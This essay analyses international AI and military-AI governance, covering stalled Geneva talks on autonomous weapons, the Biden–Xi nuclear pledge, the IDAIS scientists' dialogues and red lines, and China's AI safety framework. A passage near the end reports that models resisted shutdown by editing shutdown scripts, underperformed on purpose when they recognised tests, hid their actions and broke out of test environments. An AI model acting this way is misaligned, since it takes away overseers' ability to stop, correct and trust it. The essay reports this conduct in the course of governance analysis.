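Russia stopped the conference before lunch on the first day by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Without an agenda, delegates negotiated informally behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces what then happened to the main sentence. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, describes the same outcome.

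| Stage of the conference | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
| Friday night | Produce "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
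| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

At each step the majority gave something up to keep Russia and the United States in the talks. Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" to the end, and its head of delegation said Moscow had sent no instructions allowing it. The experts must now report by 2028. They will also recommend whether the result should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. The Red Cross's view seems better justified, since a binding protocol would again need consensus.

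The majority has another option. Any party can formally propose a protocol, and if 65 of the 128 agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Supporters appear to have enough votes. But under the convention, such a conference adopts protocols the same way states adopted the original treaty, which was by consensus, so Russia could argue that its veto still applies. Governments could avoid this by negotiating outside the convention, as they did over landmines in the 1990s. That would probably produce a strong treaty that the United States, China and Russia did not join.

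### Russia's objections and the American position

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law, the body of rules on how armies may fight, covers autonomous weapons, according to the independent Russian outlet The Insider. The outlet adds that Moscow accused the EU of politicising the talks. Russia's legal argument is partly sound, because humanitarian law already forbids attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a computer picks the target. But the law does not settle how much a commander must know about what a weapon will do after launch, and most supporters of a treaty want it to address this.

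Russia's choice of forum is harder to defend. It has long said that the subject belongs in Geneva and that a parallel discussion in New York would undermine the convention. In October 2025 its delegate told the First Committee that Russia remained dedicated to the convention, wanted to strengthen it and welcomed the experts' work, according to a United Nations transcript. A year later Russia used its veto to block the convention's own conference. It has therefore opposed discussion both in New York, where it can be outvoted, and under the convention, where it can't. Campaigners told The Straits Times that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. It may also want to develop them without restrictions.

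The United States wants voluntary guidelines. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on them, a month after the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Bessent's televised remark about keeping humans in military decisions, made on the Friday of the conference, does not contradict the American position in Geneva, because a government can intend to keep people in charge and still refuse a treaty that would require it to.

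The Russian veto also spared some other governments from having to use their own. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Britain, South Korea and Japan neither opposed nor abstained when the Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2025. Voting for a future negotiation in New York was easy for them, since nothing would happen unless the Geneva talks reached agreement.

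### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. How much this means depends on the definition. China's position paper for the Geneva talks that year lists five features, and a second paper in 2022 used them to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones:

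- The weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop abilities that go beyond what people expected.

On the most natural reading of China's definition, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Suppose an army sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for tanks, and it finds and attacks one without human approval, although an operator could have called it back. The drone is lethal and chooses its own target, but it can be stopped, it looks for a particular kind of target, and it does not learn in flight. China's definition would therefore allow it, even if its targets were soldiers instead of tanks.

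The Red Cross would ban that second version, because it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict. It would restrict other autonomous weapons. Its proposal would therefore affect weapons that armies want and in some cases may already have.

A weapon with all five features would be of little use to any army, since it could turn on the side that launched it. It would already be illegal, because humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks. A ban limited to such weapons would not require China to give up anything useful, and China could truthfully say that it had supported a ban. This probably explains why China abstains at the UN in New York. Voting yes would support negotiations that might produce a wider definition, and voting no would appear to contradict its speeches about human control.

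However, the features about stopping and learning describe almost exactly what AI researchers mean by loss of control. China listed these features for weapons five years before its ambassador spoke of a "stop button" at the Security Council. They could be a better starting point for talks about AI agents than for a treaty on drones.

### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI that runs alongside the UN. The series is separate from the civilian AI safety summits that began at Bletchley, and it covers the main topic they leave out, military AI.

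At the first summit on military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, about sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" on responsible use. Russia did not, because the hosts had not invited it after its invasion of Ukraine. The United States also presented its own political declaration on military AI at the summit. Dozens of its allies later joined the declaration, but China and Russia did not.

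About sixty countries also endorsed a longer "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it, and Russia was again not invited. Beijing gave no detailed reason. One possible reason is a sentence that asked for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, China voted for the UN resolution on military AI from the same two sponsors, so it evidently did not object to the hosts or the subject. It may have preferred a text from a body where every country has a vote.

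The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, won less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed. Some delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitate to sign anything jointly. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each country is willing to accept limits but fears being the only one to keep them.

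Both leading AI powers left the summit process within three years. China left first, while the Biden administration was still promoting the process, and the United States left after a change of president. The texts had also become more specific, so the fall from 60 signatories to 35 partly reflects how much governments were asked to accept, and does not necessarily make the later text a lesser achievement.

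### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

The United States and China made their most important commitment about military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. They also stressed that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's readout contained the same commitment.

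The sentence is not a treaty. The presidents signed nothing, their legislatures had no part in it, and compliance cannot be checked. Either government could abandon it without notifying the other, and Biden had only two months left in office. It still has some force because both governments published it and either can cite it against the other. aisafetychina credits it to the official talks on AI in Geneva the previous May. That is generous, since participants remembered the meeting as a disappointment, but officials may have continued the discussion elsewhere.

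The commitment covers the "decision to use" nuclear weapons. It does not mention the steps that lead to the decision, which are where armed forces are most likely to want AI:

- **Early warning.** Software can combine satellite and radar data and judge whether missiles are coming.
- **Decision support.** Software can estimate what the enemy intends, propose responses and rank them.
- **Communications.** Software can route orders and decide which messages get through when networks fail.

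Suppose a warning system reports that an attack is 95% certain and that missiles will arrive in twelve minutes. The president trusts it and orders a launch. The order complies with the Lima sentence because a human made the decision, even if the system misclassified a satellite launch as an attack. Klare also mentions that false or corrupted data could "poison" such a system and lead to a hasty launch.

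In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. The same phrase later appeared in Seoul. "Informing" would cover at least some warning and decision support. The Mexican resolution of 2025 went further and demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems themselves.

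France, Russia, Britain and the United States all voted against that resolution, along with Israel and North Korea. China was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that did not. The United States, Britain and France had all made a broader promise on human control than China has, so their votes probably don't mean that they care less about it. They were more likely objecting to being told what to do about their own command systems in a text that also looks forward to the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, also names the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's main limits.

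### Extending the pledge

In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed building on the Lima sentence. More countries, including Russia, Britain and France, would join it, and the UN would take it up. The United States and China would also make it more detailed by agreeing on ways to assess risks and on "red lines" that both could accept. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also includes red lines in nuclear command among the subjects suitable for talks, but she warns that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Neither scholar speaks for the Chinese government.

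Adding countries is the easier half of the task. Britain and France have already made promises that go further than the sentence. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India told the First Committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". Counting China and the United States, five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted the principle.

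Russia is the most important country that has not agreed to the Lima sentence. The three countries could discuss it in the nuclear dialogue they promised in Shenzhen. Russia's vote against the Mexican resolution is weak evidence that it would refuse, since Britain and France also voted against the resolution. Putin has said since 2020 that people must ultimately control machines, so he could agree to the Lima sentence without contradicting himself.

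A more detailed pledge would be harder to agree on. Governments can easily accept a red line against letting software launch a weapon, because none admits to wanting such a system. Extending the red line to early warning would affect systems that all three countries rely on or are building, and their armed forces would have to reveal how those systems work before anyone could check compliance. A useful intermediate step would be a promise that no AI system will be the only source of a warning, so that officers always compare its output with an independent source. This would prevent the twelve-minute case above if the independent source showed nothing, and each country could adopt it without disclosing any software.

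### Sponsors, wording and procedure

A vote forces a government to choose a side, which a careful speech can avoid, but the choice also depends on who wrote the text and what it might lead to. In December 2025, 177 countries supported a general resolution against an arms race in space and two opposed it. A resolution against being the first to place weapons there, which promoted a draft treaty from China and Russia, got 123 votes in favour and 52 against. Few of the 52 can have wanted weapons in space. Western governments also object to the draft treaty itself, so who wrote it does not fully explain the difference.

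On the same day, China also voted against a Japanese text on nuclear disarmament that urged nuclear powers to honour their promises not to attack countries without nuclear weapons, although China has made that promise itself and is prouder of it than most. In early December 2026, 75 countries at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked nuclear powers to keep humans in control of those weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. They reject the treaty, so their absence is not evidence of their views on AI.

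A yes vote can also mislead, because a state may vote for a resolution on autonomous weapons without supporting a treaty. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution, which passed with 166 votes. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the text contained no mandate for treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, had fought to keep one out.

Votes on single paragraphs help show which parts of a text a state opposes. In 2023 Russia announced that it would oppose four paragraphs of the draft on autonomous weapons as well as the whole draft, according to a United Nations record of the meeting. Changes in a state's vote are also informative when the text stays much the same. The United States switched its vote on military AI between 2024 and 2025, and this is one of the clearest signals in these records because the president had changed while the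 sponsors and subject stayed the same. The next president could switch it back, whereas Russia has voted no under the same leader since the first of these resolutions in 2023.

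## What Chinese and Russian researchers say

Several of China's most eminent computer scientists have signed warnings that AI poses catastrophic or even existential risks. Their signatures are evidence of the government's views only where an idea can be traced from the scientists' texts to a rule, a budget or an institution.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, is the most outspoken. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, quote his speech to the 2024 World AI Conference, in which he described AI as a new species many times more powerful than people and said that "if we don’t do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A year later he told Jin (2025), in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that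 artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than expected and that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, came with no theoretical guarantees. Xi has written Yao a public letter praising his scientific work, so these remarks evidently have not ruined his career.

### Five dialogues, from Oxford to London

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Yao and three colleagues brought more than twenty scientists and policy experts to a country house near Oxford. The other hosts were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. This was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the best-known Track 2 meetings on the subject. Only some participants signed the resulting statement, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang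 founded.

Meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London followed. The counts below come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and are approximate, because another IDAIS page adds Zhang to the Venice signatories.

| Meeting | Main subject | Signatories based in China |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Shared research and rules | 4 of 19 |
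| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | 13 of 24 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans and safety checks | 11 of 31 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | 15 of 32 |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao and Zhang, among others |

Twenty-five people based in China signed at least one of the first four statements, and at least seven of them have posts at Tsinghua. The signatories include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI signed. The closest thing to official signatures came in Shanghai, from two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which the industry ministry oversees.

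The Oxford signatories mostly asked for money and attention. Some participants were blunter in person. Russell said that developers who could not demonstrate the safety of their systems "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from his research centre, CHAI.

### The Beijing red lines

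In Beijing the group proposed specific limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five, under which no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
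- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The words "be able to" make three of these lines much stricter than they look. A company would have to prove that its model cannot carry out a damaging attack, not just that it has never done so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 may not have caused serious financial losses, but a system that can break into a technology company can very probably do more damage to a less careful victim. On a strict reading, developers have therefore already crossed the line on cyberattacks.

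The signatories also proposed strict enforcement. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and a country's companies could sell AI on world markets only if an international audit found that the country's rules met a common standard. Developers and governments would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), signed the statement but seem to have been open to a lower figure. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), they and the investor Kai-Fu Lee elsewhere supported safety minimums of between 10% and 20% of companies' staff or funding.

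### Emergency plans and deception

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, proposes that each country set up an authority able to detect and respond to serious AI incidents. These authorities would then agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", meaning warning signs that trigger action.

A model whose capabilities fell below an agreed "early-warning threshold" would need only limited testing. The developer of a more capable model would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. The group also asked for research on verification, so that states could eventually check each other's claims about their training runs.

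The Venice scientists wanted countries to set up national authorities first and link them afterwards. In September 2026, the United States and China instead agreed on a channel for AI incidents before saying which companies would have to report to whom.

The text exists in two versions. In the one Gardels published in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, new research funds would eventually reach a third of AI research and development. The other version has "a significant fraction" instead of a third.

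By July 2025, when the group met in Shanghai, the scientists believed they had evidence that a loss of control was developing. They wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design rather than fixed later.

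### The London forecast

In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London and turned to misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the group's statement in English and Chinese. The signatories warned that, on current trends, people outside government "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. They thought that some damage was already likely but that quick action could keep it from disrupting whole societies.

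GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox support the forecast so far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) also reports that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. However, the forecast will be hard to prove wrong because "certain state-level capabilities" is vague. It could mean breaking into a browser or the very different task of staying hidden inside a power grid for months.

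The London proposals are more precise. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model would be tested before release and, where necessary, delayed. They would put this in a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary promises alone. The signatories considered delays particularly important for open-weight models. For biology, they wanted developers of open models to filter dangerous material out of the training data and governments to require DNA manufacturers to screen every order.

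Delays for open-weight models would burden Chinese companies most, so the signatures of Yao, Zhang and the other Chinese scientists are more informative than they would be on a general warning. The figures in the closing appeal deserve less attention because they differ between versions. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation.

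In Beijing, the signatories warned of danger "within our lifetimes", mainly from machines that escape human control. In London, they warned of danger "within the next year", mainly from criminals using AI, and listed loss of control among the broader risks ahead. The focus probably changed because models became good at hacking first, not because the scientists had become less worried about loss of control. The new focus is also closer to their governments' concerns.

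### Shared reports and open letters

Mostly the same people represent China in other scientific work on AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among its authors. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write an earlier edition.

Chinese participation is broader in the Singapore Consensus, a list of research problems that Singapore's government has twice invited scientists to draw up. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists two Chinese members on a planning committee of eight. In 2026, the steering committee had five Chinese members out of fourteen. The more than 100 contributors that year included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list included no one from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or the US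 government. All contributors took part as individuals.

Casper and Mindermann argue for working together mainly because safety research, outside sensitive intellectual property, helps every country while giving up little competitive advantage. This is convincing for some of the priorities. A method of removing dangerous knowledge from an open model so thoroughly that nobody can train it back in would help Beijing and Washington equally. The argument is less convincing for tests of hacking ability, which are risky to share. One of the ten principles in a companion report on AI agents is that every agent should have an identity others can trace. If developers adopted it, the victim of a break-in could tell whose agent was responsible, and the US–China incident channel would become much easier to use.

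Signing an open letter takes less effort than writing a research agenda, and letters can demand more. In May 2023 Zeng and other Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, went further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it (see *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). The proposals from the Beijing and Venice dialogues were narrower. They would have prohibited systems with particular dangerous abilities, but allowed a developer to go ahead with a very capable system if it could prove the system safe.

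### The China AI Safety and Development Association

After Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, some of the Chinese scientists wanted one too. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role during 2024, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025.

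Singer and colleagues list Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT among the coalition's members. The China Center for Information Industry Development, an arm of the industry ministry, is also a member, though it has little connection to AI. It may have been included to provide administrative help or to speak for economic development. Forming a coalition also meant the government did not have to choose a winner among the competing groups.

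In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by Singer and colleagues, describes the same lack of resources. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests it was meant for foreign readers. Its name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

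Its legal status is unclear. Fu Ying wrote that the association was "established with government support", and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* found no clear indication that it was a formal government office, although some of its members belong to ministries and the state supervises them all. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported that the association hosted a full session of the World AI Conference in July 2025, where Shanghai's executive vice mayor and the head of one of the planning agency's research centres spoke.

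CnAISDA acts like a state institute abroad but not in China, where it tests no models itself, cannot ask companies for access to them, and leaves any testing to its members. Singer and colleagues think the government supports it mainly to gain a place in the international discussion. Foreign institutes now at least have a contact in China, though American ones have to be careful because the US government put BAAI on its export blacklist in March 2025. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but it raises legal concerns about it.

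### How typical the signatories are

In spring 2024 Concordia AI counted the papers on frontier AI safety to which researchers in China had contributed substantially. It found nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that, for a total of roughly 130. The count excludes work on small models but includes topics such as watermarks and resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Researchers can work on these topics without believing that AI could escape human control.

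Concordia AI also identified 11 research groups with a senior researcher behind at least three of the papers. Most were at universities in Beijing and Shanghai, and eight had a leading researcher with a major professional honour. The field was small but had strong researchers. These figures are more than two years old, and the field has probably grown a good deal since.

Concern about extreme risks extended beyond the people who attend international dialogues. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements. In late 2023 he wrote in two Communist Party newspapers that artificial general intelligence might lead to the "extinction of humanity". Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for general AI, raised the issue of loss of control in a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body. Such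 articles and speeches are better evidence of domestic debate than the IDAIS statements because they were addressed to Chinese audiences.

Larger groups use milder language. In April 2026, *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) reported on a joint initiative by 16 Chinese scientific and technological associations. They called for AI that serves the public good and puts people first, and for guarding against risks, which are goals almost any government could endorse. Three months later, Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai featured Bengio, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The circle of people who discuss loss of control with foreigners is still fairly small.

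Chinese sceptics mostly dispute how much priority the danger should get, not whether it exists. A long report by a major state-affiliated think tank, described in AI Safety in China, accepts that general AI might escape control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely to happen soon. Many Western researchers would agree. Fu Ying disagrees with Bengio about open models. She accepts that they may be easier to misuse but argues that their openness helps people find problems. Her argument is respectable, and it also suits Chinese companies. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem as long as those models lagged.

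Surveys of researchers are of limited help. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would outperform people at every task, and 352 replied. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of this happening within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. This seems at odds with Jake Sullivan's impression that the Chinese are less convinced than Americans that such AI is coming. But the survey is a decade old, the Asian group was not only Chinese, and the comparison is about timing, not danger.

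Polls of the Chinese public are weaker evidence still. In March 2024 The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, found that 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of them were under 35, and the pollsters did not make clear what "loss of control" meant. Concordia AI knew of no Chinese poll on AI with a fully representative sample. The polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries that year whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 83% agreed in China, compared with 39% in the United States. Its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the population. The two polls do not necessarily conflict, because someone could easily see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and still think AI might lead to loss of control.

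Under its revised AI strategy, the Russian government aims to raise the share of citizens who trust AI from 55% in 2022 to at least 80% in 2030. Trust in AI can mean confidence in a bank's chatbot or a hospital's scanner, so the figure doesn't measure how many Russians fear losing control of advanced systems. The target suggests that the government sees public doubt mainly as an obstacle to using the technology.

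### Russian researchers

No signatory of the first four dialogues lists a Russian institution. The same is true of the contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, who came from 13 countries.

This is weak evidence of what Russian researchers think, because the organisers chose whom to invite. Singapore, like the hosts of the early AI summits, has imposed sanctions on Russia. A Russian scientist who shared all of Yao's fears would have had few chances to sign a statement. The absence still matters in practice, because nobody in these groups can do in Moscow what Xue Lan can do in Beijing, which is to repeat an argument he heard in Venice to the State Council, which he advises. Anyone who wants the Kremlin to take loss of control seriously has to rely on Sber, Chinese contacts or Putin's own reading.

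### From the dialogues to policy

The dialogues' best-documented link is to CnAISDA. Yao and Xue signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and the institutes they lead hosted the association's launch five months after the Venice statement. Its founding document, which Singer and colleagues reprint, resembles those statements in substance as well as tone.

| Beijing and Venice statements, 2024 | CnAISDA's founding document, 2025 |
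|---|---|
| Cooperation "is achievable despite geopolitical tensions" | Countries show "strong willingness toward cooperation", also "despite geopolitical tensions" |
| Governments need "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" | The world should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |
| "Early-warning thresholds" for models that come near a red line | "Early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks |
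| Governments register the largest models and training runs | Nothing similar |
| Developers submit a safety case, and independent experts may have to approve it | Nothing similar |

The same people were involved, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Ideas from the dialogues reached an organisation that the Chinese government supports, but without the parts that would have burdened companies. The Chinese version of the document is also weaker than the English one. It calls for early warning about dangerous systems but does not mention thresholds.

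Other claims of influence have less evidence to support them. The organisers report that participants met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". They do not name the officials. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang Ya-Qin as saying that many governments, including China's, used IDAIS statements to formulate policies and regulations. He is well placed to know, but he helped found the dialogues, and he names no policy in the quotation.

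Some official language is older than the statements that supposedly inspired it. At Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing dialogue, Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines that AI must not cross. China's UN ambassador asked for a stop button three months before the Oxford dialogue. Xi's 2026 phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" appears in ethical norms that the science ministry published in 2021. Xue chaired the advisory body that wrote them. Scientists did influence official language in that case, but through an ordinary Chinese committee and before the dialogues existed.

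Xi's reference to loss of control in July 2026 is harder to explain. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that it was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She doubts that it reflects the scientists' concern, since "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or independence from foreign technology. Lu suggests that Chinese models are now good enough for their dangers to matter, and that a country that wants to lead has to share other countries' worries. Either explanation could be true whether or not anyone in Beijing had read an IDAIS statement.

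The same caution applies to crediting the London dialogue with influence in Washington. A month after the dialogue, Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, but the alarm over Claude Mythos is enough to explain his remark.

A legally required delay in releasing dangerous open-weight models would be easier to attribute to the dialogues. It was one of the London group's main requests, it is not a long-standing part of Chinese official language, and it would hurt companies that Beijing wants to succeed. If a Chinese regulator adopts such a delay with thresholds for hacking ability, and Xue or Zhang advised on the draft, there will be much stronger evidence than there is now that the dialogues changed policy.

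## China's own rules, company practice and model tests

Chinese companies largely decide for themselves whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, has explained that the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rules rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter. Most of the binding duties that regulators impose on AI companies concern what chatbots tell the public. Official guidance on loss of control has become much more specific since 2024, but companies can still ignore it.

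### The Safety Governance Framework

The main guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a new version every September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, guided the drafting of the latest one, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 introduced the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) stress that version 2.0 is not binding, but they think it may foreshadow technical standards and possibly regulations. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to that version, so they have some view of the requirements that may follow.

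In 2024 TC260 treated loss of control as a remote possibility. Its framework grouped the danger of a self-aware AI beyond human control with indirect effects such as job losses and data centres' electricity use, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0 of the framework gave loss of control more weight. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the main aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap" (China Daily).

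By September 2026, TC260 was describing behaviour that had already occurred. A box in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reports that some models kept working after users told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework lists this behaviour as a safety defect in the model, alongside "hallucination" (made-up answers), and keeps a full escape from human control among the indirect effects. The change of category matters because engineers are expected to fix defects, while nobody in particular is responsible for indirect effects on society.

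The preface to version 3.0 also discusses whether people will still be able to predict and control the result of recursive self-improvement. But the framework still makes innovation the top priority. It was published in Chinese and English in a single volume, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington, so its intended readers were not only Chinese engineers.

Biological misuse has had less attention. Version 1.0 mentioned that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and Sheehan and Singer consider the fuller treatment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in version 2.0 a significant change. Version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks that American politicians discuss, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews. However, a November 2025 white paper on arms control from another part of the Chinese government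 warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but not about AI's role in biological weapons, according to AI Safety in China.

Version 2.0 responded to the worldwide spread of open-weight models, and version 3.0 compares them with closed ones. TC260 says that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also complains that closed models have opaque safety rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. The first problem is more serious, since a safeguard that nobody can inspect may still work. But the comparison lets Chinese negotiators argue that closed American models are a safety problem too.

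TC260 also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk, under the same heading as faulty chips. An American official who proposes cooperation on "AI safety" should know that the Chinese definition covers American export controls.

### Which rules bind companies

| Rule | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes | Content, registration and security assessment of public services |
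| Emergency response guidelines, 2025 | No | How to classify, grade and respond to AI incidents |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | Yes, but with no new duties for AI developers | Support for both AI development and safety |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy, not a law | Detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents |
| Agent identity standard, 2026 | No | Identifying agents |
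| Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | No | The full range of risks, including loss of control |
| Agent safety standard | It will be; still a draft | Safety of AI agents |

*AI Safety in China* interprets the revised Cybersecurity Law mainly as a signal that the leadership cares about AI, and notes that the law does not directly address risks such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. The revision continues China's practice of adding a few AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

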